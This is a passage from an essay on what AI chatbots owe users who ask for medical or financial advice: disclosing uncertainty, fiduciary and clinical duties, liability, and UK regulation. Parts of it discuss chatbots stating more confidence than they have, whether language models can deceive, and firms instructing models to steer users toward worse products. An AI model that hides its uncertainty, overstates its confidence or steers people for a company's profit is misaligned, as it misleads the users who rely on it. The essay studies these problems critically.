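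DeVilling suggests that a model should state answers directly above 90% confidence, qualify them between 60% and 80%, and put the uncertainty first below 60%. This rule would suit trivia, but it ignores how much harm a wrong answer could do. If the chatbot were 95% confident that the man with chest pain had a strained muscle, the rule would let it tell him so without qualification.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, use the term "careless speech" for answers that seem authoritative but lack proper care for the truth. The defects they list include missing signs of uncertainty and missing context that a reader needs. They also count being misinformed as an immediate harm, separate from any injury or financial loss that follows.

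If they are right, the distinction between "wrong in itself" and "wrong because of harm" is less sharp than it looks. A man whose muscle really is strained has a true belief about his muscle but a false one about his risk, so the flat answer has harmed him slightly. Someone who counts only damage to health or savings as harm won't accept this, but that disagreement is partly about what "harm" should mean.

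A harsher charge is that chatbots "bullshit," the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar, by contrast, pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater made the charge of bullshit against ChatGPT in 2024. As Fisher (2024) explains in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, they distinguish "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing, from "soft" bullshit, which doesn't. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because a program with no attitude to the truth is indifferent to it.

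Fisher objects that having no attitude toward the truth isn't enough to count as bullshitting. The wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh," but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. By her own definition, which doesn't require a mind, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond, and it produced a detailed story. A month later it replied that there was no record of such an event. She concludes that language models can bullshit but don't have to if something checks their answers.

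Wachter and colleagues make the related point that Frankfurt's term might fit a model that developers had left unconstrained, but developers now train models to be accurate as well as pleasing. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that the charge has implausible implications and that such language is counterproductive in education.

The critics seem right that "indifferent" is too strong for a system whose developers reward it for correct answers. But the dispute matters less for hidden uncertainty than it first appears. A chatbot could check several medical sources, conclude that a strained muscle is 95% likely, and still reply, "It is a strained muscle." That isn't bullshit by Fisher's definition, but the man still doesn't learn that there is a 5% chance of something else.

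### Fairness

Hidden risk is greatest for people who can't get a second opinion. Suppose two women receive the same confident reply about a strained muscle, which doesn't mention a 5% chance of an emergency. One phones her sister, a nurse who would recognise four out of five emergencies. This reduces her chance of a missed emergency to about 1%, which is below the 2% threshold. The other has nobody to call, so her chance stays at 5%.

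The flat reply also makes the phone call less likely. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, people with a confident adviser were less likely to pay to check the advice. But the first woman can at least call her sister if the pain gets worse.

Giving information only to those who ask for it can widen the gap between people who are well informed and people who are not. Cox and colleagues cite research in which Black patients received less information from their doctors than white patients did, and patients from minority groups tended to ask fewer questions. They warn doctors not to use a patient's background to guess how much the patient wants to know. Their evidence comes from clinics, but the same could happen with a chatbot that reveals its confidence only when asked, because the users who ask are probably those who already know that a fluent answer can be wrong.

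People without a doctor may also have the most to gain from a chatbot, so refusing to answer whenever there is doubt could hurt the people fairness is meant to protect. "See a doctor" doesn't help much either if they can't afford one. Doctors have a better method called safety-netting, in which they tell patients which changes should make them seek help. A chatbot could add advice that the second woman can use without knowing any nurses, such as "Call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm or jaw, or if you feel faint or short of breath."

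Being open about uncertainty may not make safety-netting work better. In Cox's study, people who heard more about the uncertainty were not significantly more likely to say they would return if their symptoms got worse. Most said they would return anyway, and saying so is easier than paying for another visit or taking another day off work.

Someone who cares only about the total amount of harm may find all this irrelevant. A chatbot could reduce missed emergencies overall while leaving the remaining ones concentrated among people with no other source of advice. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much weight we give to the worst off, and we can't settle that by measuring accuracy better.

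### Responsibility

The person who acts on AI advice often takes the blame when the advice is wrong. A radiologist who misses a tumour after accepting a program's confident reading has to face the patient, and a husband who moves the couple's savings on a chatbot's recommendation has to explain any loss to his wife.

We usually excuse people for mistakes they could not have foreseen, but hidden uncertainty makes it hard to know when that excuse applies. If the program reported all 60 results that day with equal confidence, the radiologist had no sign from it that this scan was more doubtful than the other 59. It is still easy to say afterwards that she should have checked, because everyone knows that AI can be wrong. She could have checked every scan as carefully as she would have without the program, but then there would have been little point in having it.

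A standing disclaimer makes this worse, because the company can point to it after a mistake and shift the blame to the user. Wachter and colleagues compared companies' descriptions of their chatbots with their warnings. Microsoft said using its Bing chatbot was like having a research assistant, but elsewhere told users to check the facts before making decisions based on its answers.

Disclosing uncertainty also shifts some responsibility to the user. If the man with chest pain hears about the 5% and stays at home, the choice is more clearly his. That is fair if he understood the figure and could realistically have sought care, but much less fair if he couldn't afford to or if the chatbot buried the figure in a page of caveats. This is a reason to tell users about doubts they can act on. A company that lists every conceivable doubt may be protecting itself more than its users.

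### When a confident answer does more good

The most serious reply is that being open about uncertainty could lead to deaths or lost savings, because people often fail to act on probabilities. In experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggerating the AI's confidence made people's final answers more accurate. A saver who hears that the market will recover may also be less likely to sell in a panic than one who hears that it probably will.

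Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people with chest pain and a 5% risk, "You need to go to hospital now," and 90 of them go. If it tells them instead that they probably have a strained muscle, with a 5% chance of an emergency, only 60 go. With the same costs as before, the results would be:

| | Expected unneeded visits | Expected missed emergencies | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident instruction | 85.5 | 0.5 | 110.5 |
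| Candid answer | 57 | 2 | 157 |

In this invented example, candour leads to 1.5 more missed emergencies per 100 people, so anyone who defends it has to explain why it is worth that harm.

An adviser can be firm about what to do while being honest about the facts, for example by saying, "Go to hospital now. This is probably a strained muscle, but there is about a one in twenty chance that it is dangerous." The recommendation deserves confidence because a 5% chance of danger is well above the threshold for going to hospital, even though an emergency is unlikely. This wording might persuade nearly as many people as the instruction alone, but that would need testing. Candour and good results often seem to conflict because people treat confidence in a diagnosis and confidence in a recommendation as the same thing.

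Honesty also allows exceptions. Kvanvig writes that all sides in the debate about assertion accept that its norms can be overridden, and that it is legitimate to break one if a life is at stake. For example, a bystander who shouts "That wire is live!" without being sure has done nothing wrong.

Exaggeration is harder to defend as a standing policy for millions of people. The policy would also apply to the father alone with his child, who has good reason to stay at home. It would stop working once users noticed how often "you need to go now" led to a wasted evening. And the company would decide when to exaggerate for its users' good, even though it may gain customers by sounding sure.

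Suppose careful trials found that even a firm, honest recommendation led to more deaths than an exaggerated one. Someone who judges by results should then favour exaggeration, while someone who puts autonomy first should reject it, at least unless users had agreed to it. More data wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both sides could accept the same figures. Letting people choose in advance between full explanations and plain instructions would help, but many would never change the setting, so the developer would have to pick a default for them.

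### Human advisers who hide doubt

Doctors and financial advisers also sound surer than they should. Cox and colleagues found in an earlier study that doctors did not always tell patients when they were unsure of a diagnosis. It may seem unfair to demand more from a chatbot than from a person.

But the UK's medical regulator, the General Medical Council, tells doctors to explain to patients when they are uncertain about a diagnosis. If many doctors fail to do so, that is a reason to improve doctors, and it doesn't make the same failure acceptable in a chatbot.

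Patients also have more ways to detect doubt in a doctor than in a chatbot. A doctor may reveal it by pausing, ordering a test or asking to see the patient again next week. A chatbot's text can read just as smoothly when the answer is a guess as when it is well established. An overconfident model can mislead everyone who asks it a similar question, whereas an overconfident doctor misleads only her own patients. Asking the same model again doesn't provide an independent opinion.

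Comparing chatbots with human advisers matters when we ask what candour would achieve. If users leave a candid chatbot for a relative who is certain about everything, they may end up with worse advice. This gives developers a reason to express doubt in ways that people can tolerate, but not to make the chatbot sound certain about everything too.

### Fear and therapeutic privilege

Doctors could once justify keeping doubts to themselves by appealing to therapeutic privilege, the idea that a doctor may withhold information from a patient when disclosing it would itself cause serious harm. *An "ethics of strangers"?* traces approval of kindly deception back to the Hippocratic school, while modern medical ethics generally takes a negative view of it. As late as the twentieth century, many people thought it acceptable for a doctor to hide a diagnosis of terminal cancer to avoid distress.

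The idea is still somewhat persuasive when the information is uncertain and the label is frightening. *A principle-based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis* discusses young people who may be at risk of psychosis. Many will never develop it, but the warning could harm even them by leaving them feeling fragile or damaged, and might make them give up on goals they could have reached.

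Some patients also don't want to know. *Patients' preference approach to overcome the moral implications of family-centred decisions* cites a UK study in which 13% of patients wanted to hear only good news. Too many doubts can make it hard to act. A saver who reads about every way a share fund could fail may leave all her money in a current account, where inflation slowly reduces its value.

Modern versions of the privilege are narrow. *Practical dilemmas and communication reconstruction of patients' right to informed consent* proposes rules for China that would limit it to serious and concrete harm from the disclosure itself, and would never let a doctor completely conceal a diagnosis from a patient who asks. Ordinary worry doesn't meet that test. The extra worry in Cox's study was modest, and some participants found the candid doctor more reassuring because they could tell he had considered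 cancer. *Hii Chii Kok v (1) Ooi Peng Jin London Lucien*, an article on the disclosure of medical risks, quotes a finding that few court cases mentioned the privilege and none had accepted it as a defence.

A chatbot has an especially weak claim to this privilege, which depends on judging how a particular patient will react. *An "ethics of strangers"?* points out that when the doctor doesn't know the patient, this judgement is no more than an educated guess. A chatbot with a long record of someone's conversations may have more information about them than a hospital doctor on a night shift, but it can't sit with them after bad news or notice the next morning that they have stopped eating.

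The worry about paralysis is a better reason for choosing which doubts to mention than for hiding them all. Under the assumptions in the hospital example, a one in a thousand chance of an emergency wouldn't justify a visit, so the chatbot could leave it out unless the man asked. A 5% chance would change what he should do, so the chatbot should mention it and tell him how to respond. Cox and colleagues similarly think doctors should lean towards disclosure unless the patient has made clear that they don't want it.

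A doctor can't simply wait for questions. Few patients with a headache know that a normal CT scan doesn't rule out bleeding around the brain, so most won't ask about it. A chatbot could offer a choice, such as "Would you like to hear about less likely but more serious causes?", but that question alone would frighten some people. How much an adviser should protect them is a matter of judgement, and people who value peace of mind more highly will judge it differently.

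### Can a chatbot deceive?

A chatbot may be unable to deceive anyone if it has no beliefs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) holds that deception requires an agent to mislead someone while privately keeping an accurate understanding of the facts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a language model's beliefs are far less stable than a person's or an animal's and can easily change with context.

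LLaMA-3's stated confidence was far higher than its internal probability, but that doesn't establish deception by this standard. A probability attached to the letter B on an exam question isn't obviously a belief, and the gap doesn't show that the model was trying to conceal anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go much further. They argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a chatbot's output "It is a strained muscle" isn't a statement, so it can't be a dishonest one. *Chatting with Bots* takes a position in between and treats chatbots as "proto-assertors," whose output falls short of full assertion.

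Philosophers also disagree about what deception is, and *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) summarises the dispute. Some think deception must be intentional, while others think it can happen even if the deceiver doesn't believe the claim is false. Some also count omissions that leave a person with a false belief. A chatbot that hides the 5% might deceive the man on the broadest of these views, but can't on the strictest.

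Someone misled by a chatbot is in the same danger whether or not the chatbot has beliefs. A fuel gauge has no beliefs, but a driver who trusts one that reads "half full" when the tank is nearly empty will still be stranded. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly compares chatbots to scientific instruments. Mallory thinks that a chatbot's words are literally meaningless but that people can still learn from them, as they can from an instrument. If people can learn from an instrument, a badly designed one can also mislead them.

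We would call a manufacturer dishonest if it knowingly sold a faulty gauge, though we wouldn't call the gauge dishonest. We can judge an AI company in the same way because its employees have beliefs and intentions. If they know from testing that a kind of answer is wrong 5% of the time, and that users take it as certain, then leaving out the doubt comes close to deception by omission. If they never tested it, they were careless rather than deceptive. If they tested it properly but made an honest mistake about how users would read it, they may have misled people without deceiving them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) draws the same distinction between deceiving someone and misleading them by accident.

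Moving the question to the company answers most of the objection, but philosophers disagree about whether it answers the rest. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) consider cases in which people use an AI system to make assertions on their behalf, somewhat as a company speaks through a press officer. That comparison fits a bank whose chatbot explains the bank's own fees, but it fits less well when a general chatbot answers a question about chest pain that nobody at the company has seen.

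Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that treating the chatbot as a stand-in for its owner leaves a gap in responsibility. A speaker who tells someone something takes on a commitment to that particular listener, who can later demand an explanation. Löhr thinks we must either accept that chatbots don't really speak or broaden our idea of responsibility to include them. The man with chest pain could ask a friend, "Why did you tell me it was a strained muscle?" The company can be held responsible for training and selling a model that left out the 5%, but it can't answer his question as the friend could, because nobody there chose the words.

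## What does an AI adviser owe if it is neither a fiduciary nor a clinician?

An AI adviser without a licence should at least ask for facts that could change its answer, tell users how sure it is, and refer them elsewhere when it can't handle a question. People disagree about whether it owes more, and about which company must make sure it meets these duties. The duties of human advisers are a good place to start, because courts have had to explain why those duties exist.

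### What human advisers owe

The leading US case on investment advisers, the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963), concerned a newsletter that sent share tips to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, the publisher bought shares shortly before recommending them as long-term investments, then sold them at a profit when the price rose a few days later. It did not tell subscribers about these trades.

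The court held that the publisher's claim to have given honest advice didn't matter, and neither did the lack of proof that a subscriber had lost money. An investment adviser is a fiduciary, with a duty of "utmost good faith, and full and fair disclosure of all material facts." The publisher had a reason to pick shares that would jump quickly rather than shares that would do well for years, and subscribers couldn't judge the tips properly without knowing that.

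The court worried about unconscious bias as well as deliberate cheating, which makes the case relevant to AI. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a company may gain customers if its chatbot sounds certain, so it has an interest in hiding doubt even if nobody there means to mislead anyone.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides the fiduciary duty into loyalty and care. Loyalty means advisers can't put their own interests first and must remove or disclose any conflicts. Care means they must know enough about a client to give suitable advice. For an ordinary saver, they should ask at least about finances, goals, investment experience and understanding of money.

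How much a financial adviser has to do depends on the service. An adviser who manages a portfolio usually has to keep their advice up to date, but one who sells a one-off plan doesn't. The same duties apply to robo-advisers, which are automated investment services, so a firm can't escape them by using software.

Doctors' duty to disclose risks also rests on dependence. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US appeals court described patients' dependence on their doctors for information as "well-nigh abject." It held that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant when deciding about treatment. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. Doctors may have to disclose even a very small chance of death or serious disability, but they needn't list every remote danger.

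The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). A pregnant woman with diabetes faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor didn't tell her, because most women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which the doctor thought was against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and a lack of oxygen caused a serious injury.

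The court held that the doctor should have told her about the risk. Doctors must also disclose a risk if they know, or ought to know, that it matters to the particular patient. The judges said that whether a risk matters can't be reduced to percentages, and that overwhelming a patient with technical detail or getting a signed consent form isn't enough.

Both courts separated disclosure from medical skill. It takes a doctor to estimate how dangerous an operation is, but the patient's right to hear about the danger doesn't come from medical science. This weakens the argument that a chatbot owes no disclosure because it isn't a doctor, but doesn't defeat it, since both cases concern doctors with patients in their care.

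Financial and medical law differ over concealment that does no damage. The SEC could get a court order against the newsletter without proving a loss. Under *Canterbury*, a patient has a claim only if the hidden risk occurs and a prudent person would have refused the treatment if told of it. Most of the 100 men who heard only "It is a strained muscle" would therefore have no claim under the medical rule, though a regulator could act for all of them under the financial rule.

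### What a chatbot lacks

Clients can rely on a professional partly because of what stands behind the advice.

| | Human professional | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | A regulator checks competence and can stop a bad adviser from practising | None |
| Knowledge of the person | Asks questions, examines the patient or reads the accounts | Mostly what the user chooses to type |
| Liability | Established duties that a client can enforce in court | Largely untested |
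| Insurance | Often compulsory | Not compulsory, though a large developer could pay from its own funds |
| Complaints route | Often a professional body or ombudsman | Usually customer support or a court |

Liability is the least settled of these. In *Counsel* magazine, Jasper Wong writes that no English court has decided whether a chatbot's provider owes users a duty of care over careless false statements. Wong thinks two UK Supreme Court decisions from 2021 suggest it does. The extent of the duty would depend heavily on how the company presents its product. If it markets an "intelligent assistant," for example, a court might hold it to the standard of a human secretary.

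Even a clear duty might not help much because, as Wong points out, few individuals would find it worthwhile to sue a company like OpenAI. Suppose the same bad advice costs 10,000 savers $1,000 each, and each has an even chance of winning in court. A claim is worth $500 on average, which wouldn't pay for many hours of a lawyer's time. So nobody sues, and the savers lose $10 million between them. A free complaints service or a group claim would help them more than a stricter duty that nobody enforces.

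### A tool or an adviser?

On the simplest view, a chatbot is an information tool, like a medical encyclopaedia or a book about pensions. The company gives a clear warning, and adults decide what to do with the information. This view has some support in *Montgomery*, where the judges noted that patients can now find medical information online and should take responsibility for the risks they choose to run.

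In *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?*, Vereckey reports that Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, also says users must bear responsibility until language models can. He suggests asking the AI to state its assumptions, its uncertainties and what information is missing, and having a second AI criticise the first one's conclusions. This is good advice, though it helps only people who know to ask.

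The comparison with a book also gets weaker as the advice becomes more personal. Every reader of a book sees the same page and knows that the author has never met them. A chatbot can ask about a user's debts, and its answer may seem to take everything into account.

One view is that anyone who does an adviser's job should meet an adviser's standard. Lo and Ross (2024), in *Generative AI from Theory to Practice*, argue that a language model can play a financial adviser convincingly, and often accurately, but lacks the sense of responsibility that the law requires of a human one. They want developers to build fiduciary principles into the model by training it on the large body of securities law and past cases. They accept that a model with this knowledge could also help people get around the rules.

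Fatchett's *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026) similarly questions the UK regulator's position that users of general-purpose chatbots are not receiving regulated advice.

An auditor can at least partly test whether an AI adviser meets a duty of care. Ross and Lo could tell that portfolios depended mainly on one answer without knowing which portfolio was right for anyone, and an auditor could run the same check on a commercial chatbot.

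Training seems unlikely to replace accountability. Woods (2026), in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo*, reports Lo's view that the duty to act in a client's best interest "has no teeth" when the adviser can't suffer consequences. Lo plans to build a model that always puts the client first and to release it for free. Even if he succeeds, a brokerage could choose a different model and tell it to favour products that earn commission, so a company has to bear the consequences.

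The SEC's version of fiduciary duty depends on the service provided, so a chatbot that answers one question about a pension wouldn't have to monitor that pension for the next twenty years. This flexibility weakens one possible objection, that full fiduciary duty is too much to ask of a free chatbot.

### Duties for the company

Jack Balkin, a US law professor, argues that technology companies such as Facebook and Google should owe their users the same duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty that the law already requires of doctors, lawyers and accountants. He calls these companies "information fiduciaries." By 2020 the idea had support from both main US parties, according to *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020).

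Balkin was concerned with personal data, and his idea extends easily to chatbots because people tell them about their symptoms and debts. A duty of confidentiality would limit what a company could do with that information, and a duty of loyalty would forbid it from using a person's questions about debt to sell them an expensive loan.

Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that fiduciary duties can work for companies whose business depends on watching their users. They fear the label would make lawmakers complacent about these companies' power and delay stronger regulation. In a passage quoted in LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, they also argue that loyalty to users would conflict with directors' duties to shareholders.

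The argument about shareholders seems weaker than the one about business models. Investment firms have shareholders too, and still owe loyalty to their clients. Directors have to seek profit within the law, and a duty to users would be part of that law. But loyalty is easier to demand from a company that charges its users than from one funded by advertising. A chatbot funded only by subscriptions is closer to an accountant than to Facebook, though that would change if its developer started selling recommendations.

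Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty of truthfulness that doesn't depend on any special relationship and would cover providers of both specialised and general models. They looked for existing duties of this kind in EU law, including human rights law, the AI Act and product liability rules, and found them limited and specific to certain sectors. They also want open, democratic processes for deciding how to align the models with truth. Beyond the effects on individual users, they worry that many small errors could gradually damage science, education and public knowledge.

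This duty would protect everyone who reads an answer, including people who never thought of the chatbot as their adviser. But advice can be true and still wrong for the person who receives it, as the reply about ibuprofen was. A broad duty of truthfulness might also cover missing context, but the company would then have to find out what medicines the man takes, which is much the same as owing him a duty of care.

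### Duties that come from a lack of authority

An adviser's lack of professional authority can also create duties. People can follow a doctor's advice without checking it because of the training, licence and liability behind it. Chatbot users have to judge more of the advice themselves, so they need to know where it is weak. A passer-by who helps an injured cyclist doesn't owe a surgeon's skill, but shouldn't pose as a doctor and should call an ambulance instead of trying to set a broken bone.

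For a chatbot, this means telling users what it is not, in words relevant to their decision. "No doctor has checked this" is more useful than "I am an AI." It also means stating the uncertainty in the particular case, asking for missing facts, and directing people to someone who can help. The chatbot should not attempt what it can't do, such as deciding from a description that a lump is harmless. Lo and Ross ask for much of this, which they call humility. They want models to gather the relevant information before advising, detect gaps in their knowledge, and defer to human judgement on ethically ambiguous questions.

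A chatbot can't ask about everything, so it needs some way to choose. If $q$ is the chance that a fact would change the advice, $L$ the harm this would prevent and $c$ the nuisance of the question, it should ask when

$$qL > c$$

Suppose one in 50 people who ask about ibuprofen takes a blood thinner, and the average harm from the wrong advice is 1,000 times the nuisance of answering a question. The expected benefit of asking about blood thinners is then 20 times the nuisance. A question about the man's job would probably not be worth the nuisance.

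These lesser duties leave out loyalty, so a chatbot could meet all of them and still recommend the fund that pays its owner the most. Loyalty should be one of them, because not steering people for profit requires no medical or financial training.

### "This is not financial advice"

Suppose a 41-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has $30,000 in savings and asks what to do with it. The chatbot tells him to keep $5,000 in cash and put $25,000 in a particular share fund, explains why this suits someone his age, and ends with "This is not financial advice." It never asks whether he has debts, and he owes $12,000 on credit cards at 22% interest.

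Using the $12,000 to pay off his cards would save him about $2,640 a year, while putting it in a fund that grows 7% a year would earn him $840. The advice costs him about $1,800 in the first year. Asking him one question would have prevented this loss.

If a chatbot is only a tool, the company has done enough, because the warning is clear and he is an adult. But the warning doesn't describe what he received, which was a sum, a product and a reason why it suited him. In an example from Lo and Ross, ChatGPT said it couldn't give specific investment advice, then suggested building an emergency fund and diversifying. That disclaimer was fairer, because the suggestions would suit almost anyone.

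A registered investment adviser couldn't escape responsibility this way. The SEC lets advisers and clients agree on a narrower service if the client understands what that means, but it doesn't let an adviser declare that it won't act as a fiduciary. It also warns that clauses limiting an adviser's liability are likely to mislead ordinary clients about their legal rights.

Those rules apply only to people who already count as advisers, so they can't be used to show that the chatbot is one. But they suggest a sensible test for disclaimers, which is whether the service stays within its stated limits. "I can explain how share funds work, but I can't tell you whether to buy one" is an honest limit if the chatbot keeps to it. Writing about English law, Wong similarly thinks it would be odd if a general disclaimer removed all responsibility from someone who gives detailed advice for a fee, but he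 also thinks a company shouldn't have to answer for everything that users can trick its chatbot into writing.

The chatbot's fault is different under the other views. By a financial adviser's standard, it failed in its duty of care, because a client's debts are among the basic facts an adviser should know. As an information fiduciary, it would clearly have been disloyal only if it gained from the choice of fund. Under a narrow duty of truthfulness, its only false sentence may be the disclaimer.

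The most practical answer comes from the duties an adviser has because it lacks authority. The chatbot should have started with "Do you have any debts, and what interest do you pay on them?" If the man preferred not to answer, it could still have told him to pay off any credit cards before investing. The same reasoning applies when a chatbot tells someone which drug to take and how much, then ends the message with "I'm not a doctor."

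### Who holds the duty

A model can't hold a duty in any useful sense, because it can't pay compensation or lose a licence, and Lo points out that it won't go to prison. The duty must therefore fall on the developer that trained it or the firm that offers it to the public.

The company that builds the model and the company that offers it to users are the same when someone uses ChatGPT directly, but they are often different when a bank or an airline has its own chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot, just as it would be for wrong information on any page of the site. Wong reports that the customer received about 650 Canadian dollars.

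One way to divide the duty is by who could have prevented the failure. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 mini almost always identified the better fund when nobody told it which one to promote. If a bank instructs such a model to promote the worse fund, the bank is responsible for the disloyalty. But if a model is overconfident about pensions in general, its developer is better placed to discover this and retrain it, though the bank should still test the chatbot before offering it to customers.

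A customer can't be expected to work out whether the firm or the developer was at fault. It would be fairer for customers to claim from the firm they dealt with, and for that firm to recover the money from the developer. This doesn't work when a small firm has signed a contract that protects the developer from such claims. Customers may then need a direct claim against the developer too, because otherwise the developer will have little reason to fix the problem, even though it is best able to do so.

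Doctors who use decision-support software still owe their patients a proper discussion of the risks. But they can't tell patients about uncertainty that the software doesn't show, so its developer owes doctors a usable signal of when the software may be wrong.

### When the alternative is no adviser

Heavier duties could leave some people with no advice. Lo and Ross report that US investment advisers had 61.9 million clients in 2022. Even if each client were a different American adult, about three quarters of adults would have had no investment adviser. Some didn't need one, but many couldn't afford one.

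For these people, imperfect advice may be much better than none, as Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation and the NOHARM tests both suggest. A duty so strict that companies withdrew their chatbots could therefore seriously harm them.

But this is an argument against refusing to answer, and it has little force against asking a few questions first. Suppose 100 people have nobody else to ask. A chatbot's advice helps 80 of them by 1 unit each and hurts the other 20 by 2 units each, for a net gain of 40. Withdrawing the chatbot would reduce the gain to zero. Now suppose it asks some questions before advising, and 20 people lose patience and leave, but only 4 of the remaining 80 get harmful advice. The net gain is

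$$76 \times 1 - 4 \times 2 = 68$$

At that error rate, the questions would do more harm than good only if more than half of the 100 people left. The figures are invented, but a developer could measure the real ones.

The alternative to AI advice is also often better than nothing. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people without AI mostly used search engines and health websites, and they were better at naming the relevant condition than people with AI. Citizens Advice gives regulated debt advice in the UK, and its *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* describes a similar problem with money. Its advisers report that some clients don't believe them when a chatbot has said something different. Others have acted on bad advice from chatbots. Citizens Advice doesn't say how often this happens, but some of these clients trusted a chatbot over a human adviser they already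 had.

Nor do chatbots reach everyone who lacks an adviser. Citizens Advice notes that 1.6 million UK adults have no phone, tablet or laptop.

It is uncomfortable that wealthy people get a fiduciary while everyone else gets a disclaimer. Some people would accept a lower standard for those who would otherwise have no adviser, as long as it leaves them better off. But that standard doesn't have to be very low. Human advice is expensive largely because it takes hours of a trained person's time, whereas a chatbot can ask another question for almost nothing. The judges in *Montgomery* considered the objection that doctors are too busy to discuss risks properly, and imposed a duty to discuss them anyway. Lack of time is a much weaker excuse for a company that runs a chatbot.

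The more demanding duties, such as monitoring a client's investments for years, could be limited to services that offer to manage money. A chatbot that refers people elsewhere should name help they can get, such as a free debt charity or a pharmacist.

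## What do law and regulators require of AI advice now?

As of December 2026, none of the main rules on AI advice in the UK, the US or the EU requires a general chatbot to tell users how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. Some rules come close. UK financial firms must help customers make informed decisions, and EU law will make developers of some medical software tell doctors how accurate it is. But most of these rules depend on who gives the advice or what the provider says it is for, and general chatbots often fall outside them.

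### Financial advice in the UK

Only businesses authorised by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) may give regulated financial advice in the UK. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in consumer finance that the FCA's board commissioned from one of the regulator's executive directors, reports that this boundary is under strain. A firm needs authorisation if it carries on a specified activity, such as advising, in relation to a specified investment "by way of business", meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury decides which activities count. The same test applies whether a bank gives advice through AI or through its employees.

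Regulated advice involves a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, while guidance gives information or narrows the options. "Share funds tend to suit people who won't need the money for years" is guidance. The 41-year-old man whose chatbot told him to put $25,000 in a particular fund, because it suited someone his age, received what looks much more like advice.

The FCA nevertheless holds that people who use general-purpose chatbots are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett disputes this. A company seems to meet each part of the test if it charges a monthly subscription and its model recommends a particular fund to a particular person. But the company didn't set out to advise on investments, and the same subscription pays for help with recipes and computer code. Mills did not settle the question, but recommended that lawyers examine how the "by way of business" test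 applies to general-purpose tools.

The regulatory boundary can leave an unregulated adviser freer to give personal advice than a regulated one. Under a recent scheme called targeted support, authorised firms may make recommendations designed for groups of people with something in common, such as savers of a similar age who hold too much in cash, but a chatbot outside the boundary can use everything a saver types. Firms complained to Mills that they can't offer the same personal help without taking on the full duties of an adviser.

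Authorised firms must also follow the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to communicate so that customers can make properly informed decisions. The Duty doesn't mention confidence levels, but it can require a firm to disclose uncertainty when it matters to the customer's choice. The firm has to work out when that is. If a pension firm's chatbot told the woman with the small pension "Your money will last" when the firm knew the chance was 80%, the firm would struggle to argue that she had made an informed decision.

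Senior managers at these firms are personally accountable for what happens in their areas. In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms that this accountability still applies when they use AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as recommend them, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Mills thinks the existing rules work well as long as AI recommends and a person decides. They become harder to apply when software makes thousands of small decisions for a customer who agreed only at the start and may not notice a loss until later.

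### What people believe about their protection

Many people don't know whether a chatbot's financial advice is regulated. In the review's survey of 5,026 consumers, 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI in financial services, 57% agreed.

Only 40% knew that they would have no formal recourse if such a tool gave them bad advice. The other 60% either wrongly believed they would be protected or said they didn't know.

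A smaller FCA survey, of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking about it, more clearly distinguishes people who were wrong about the rules from people who didn't know them. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports that 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. About a third (32%) expected compensation from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against firms, or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which can pay customers when a firm fails. The survey also found that 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on information from an AI.

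These beliefs affect how much risk a saver thinks she is taking. If advice carries a 20% chance of costing her £5,000, her expected loss is £1,000. If she wrongly believes that the ombudsman would make the company repay her, she may treat that loss as close to zero, even if a chatbot has told her about the 20% chance.

### The FCA's response

Mills recommended a review, within three to six months, of general-purpose chatbots outside the regulatory perimeter. The report came out on 6 July 2026, so the six-month deadline is 6 January 2027. The review would examine how people use chatbots for savings, pensions, mortgages and debts, what harm might result, and how the line between advice and guidance applies in a conversation. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave things as they are.

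Mills also suggested that the FCA might seek new powers in the longer term, including some under the Designated Activities Regime. This regime lets the authorities regulate a specific activity without requiring a company to obtain full authorisation. It could suit chatbots because a rule might cover only recommendations of particular investments.

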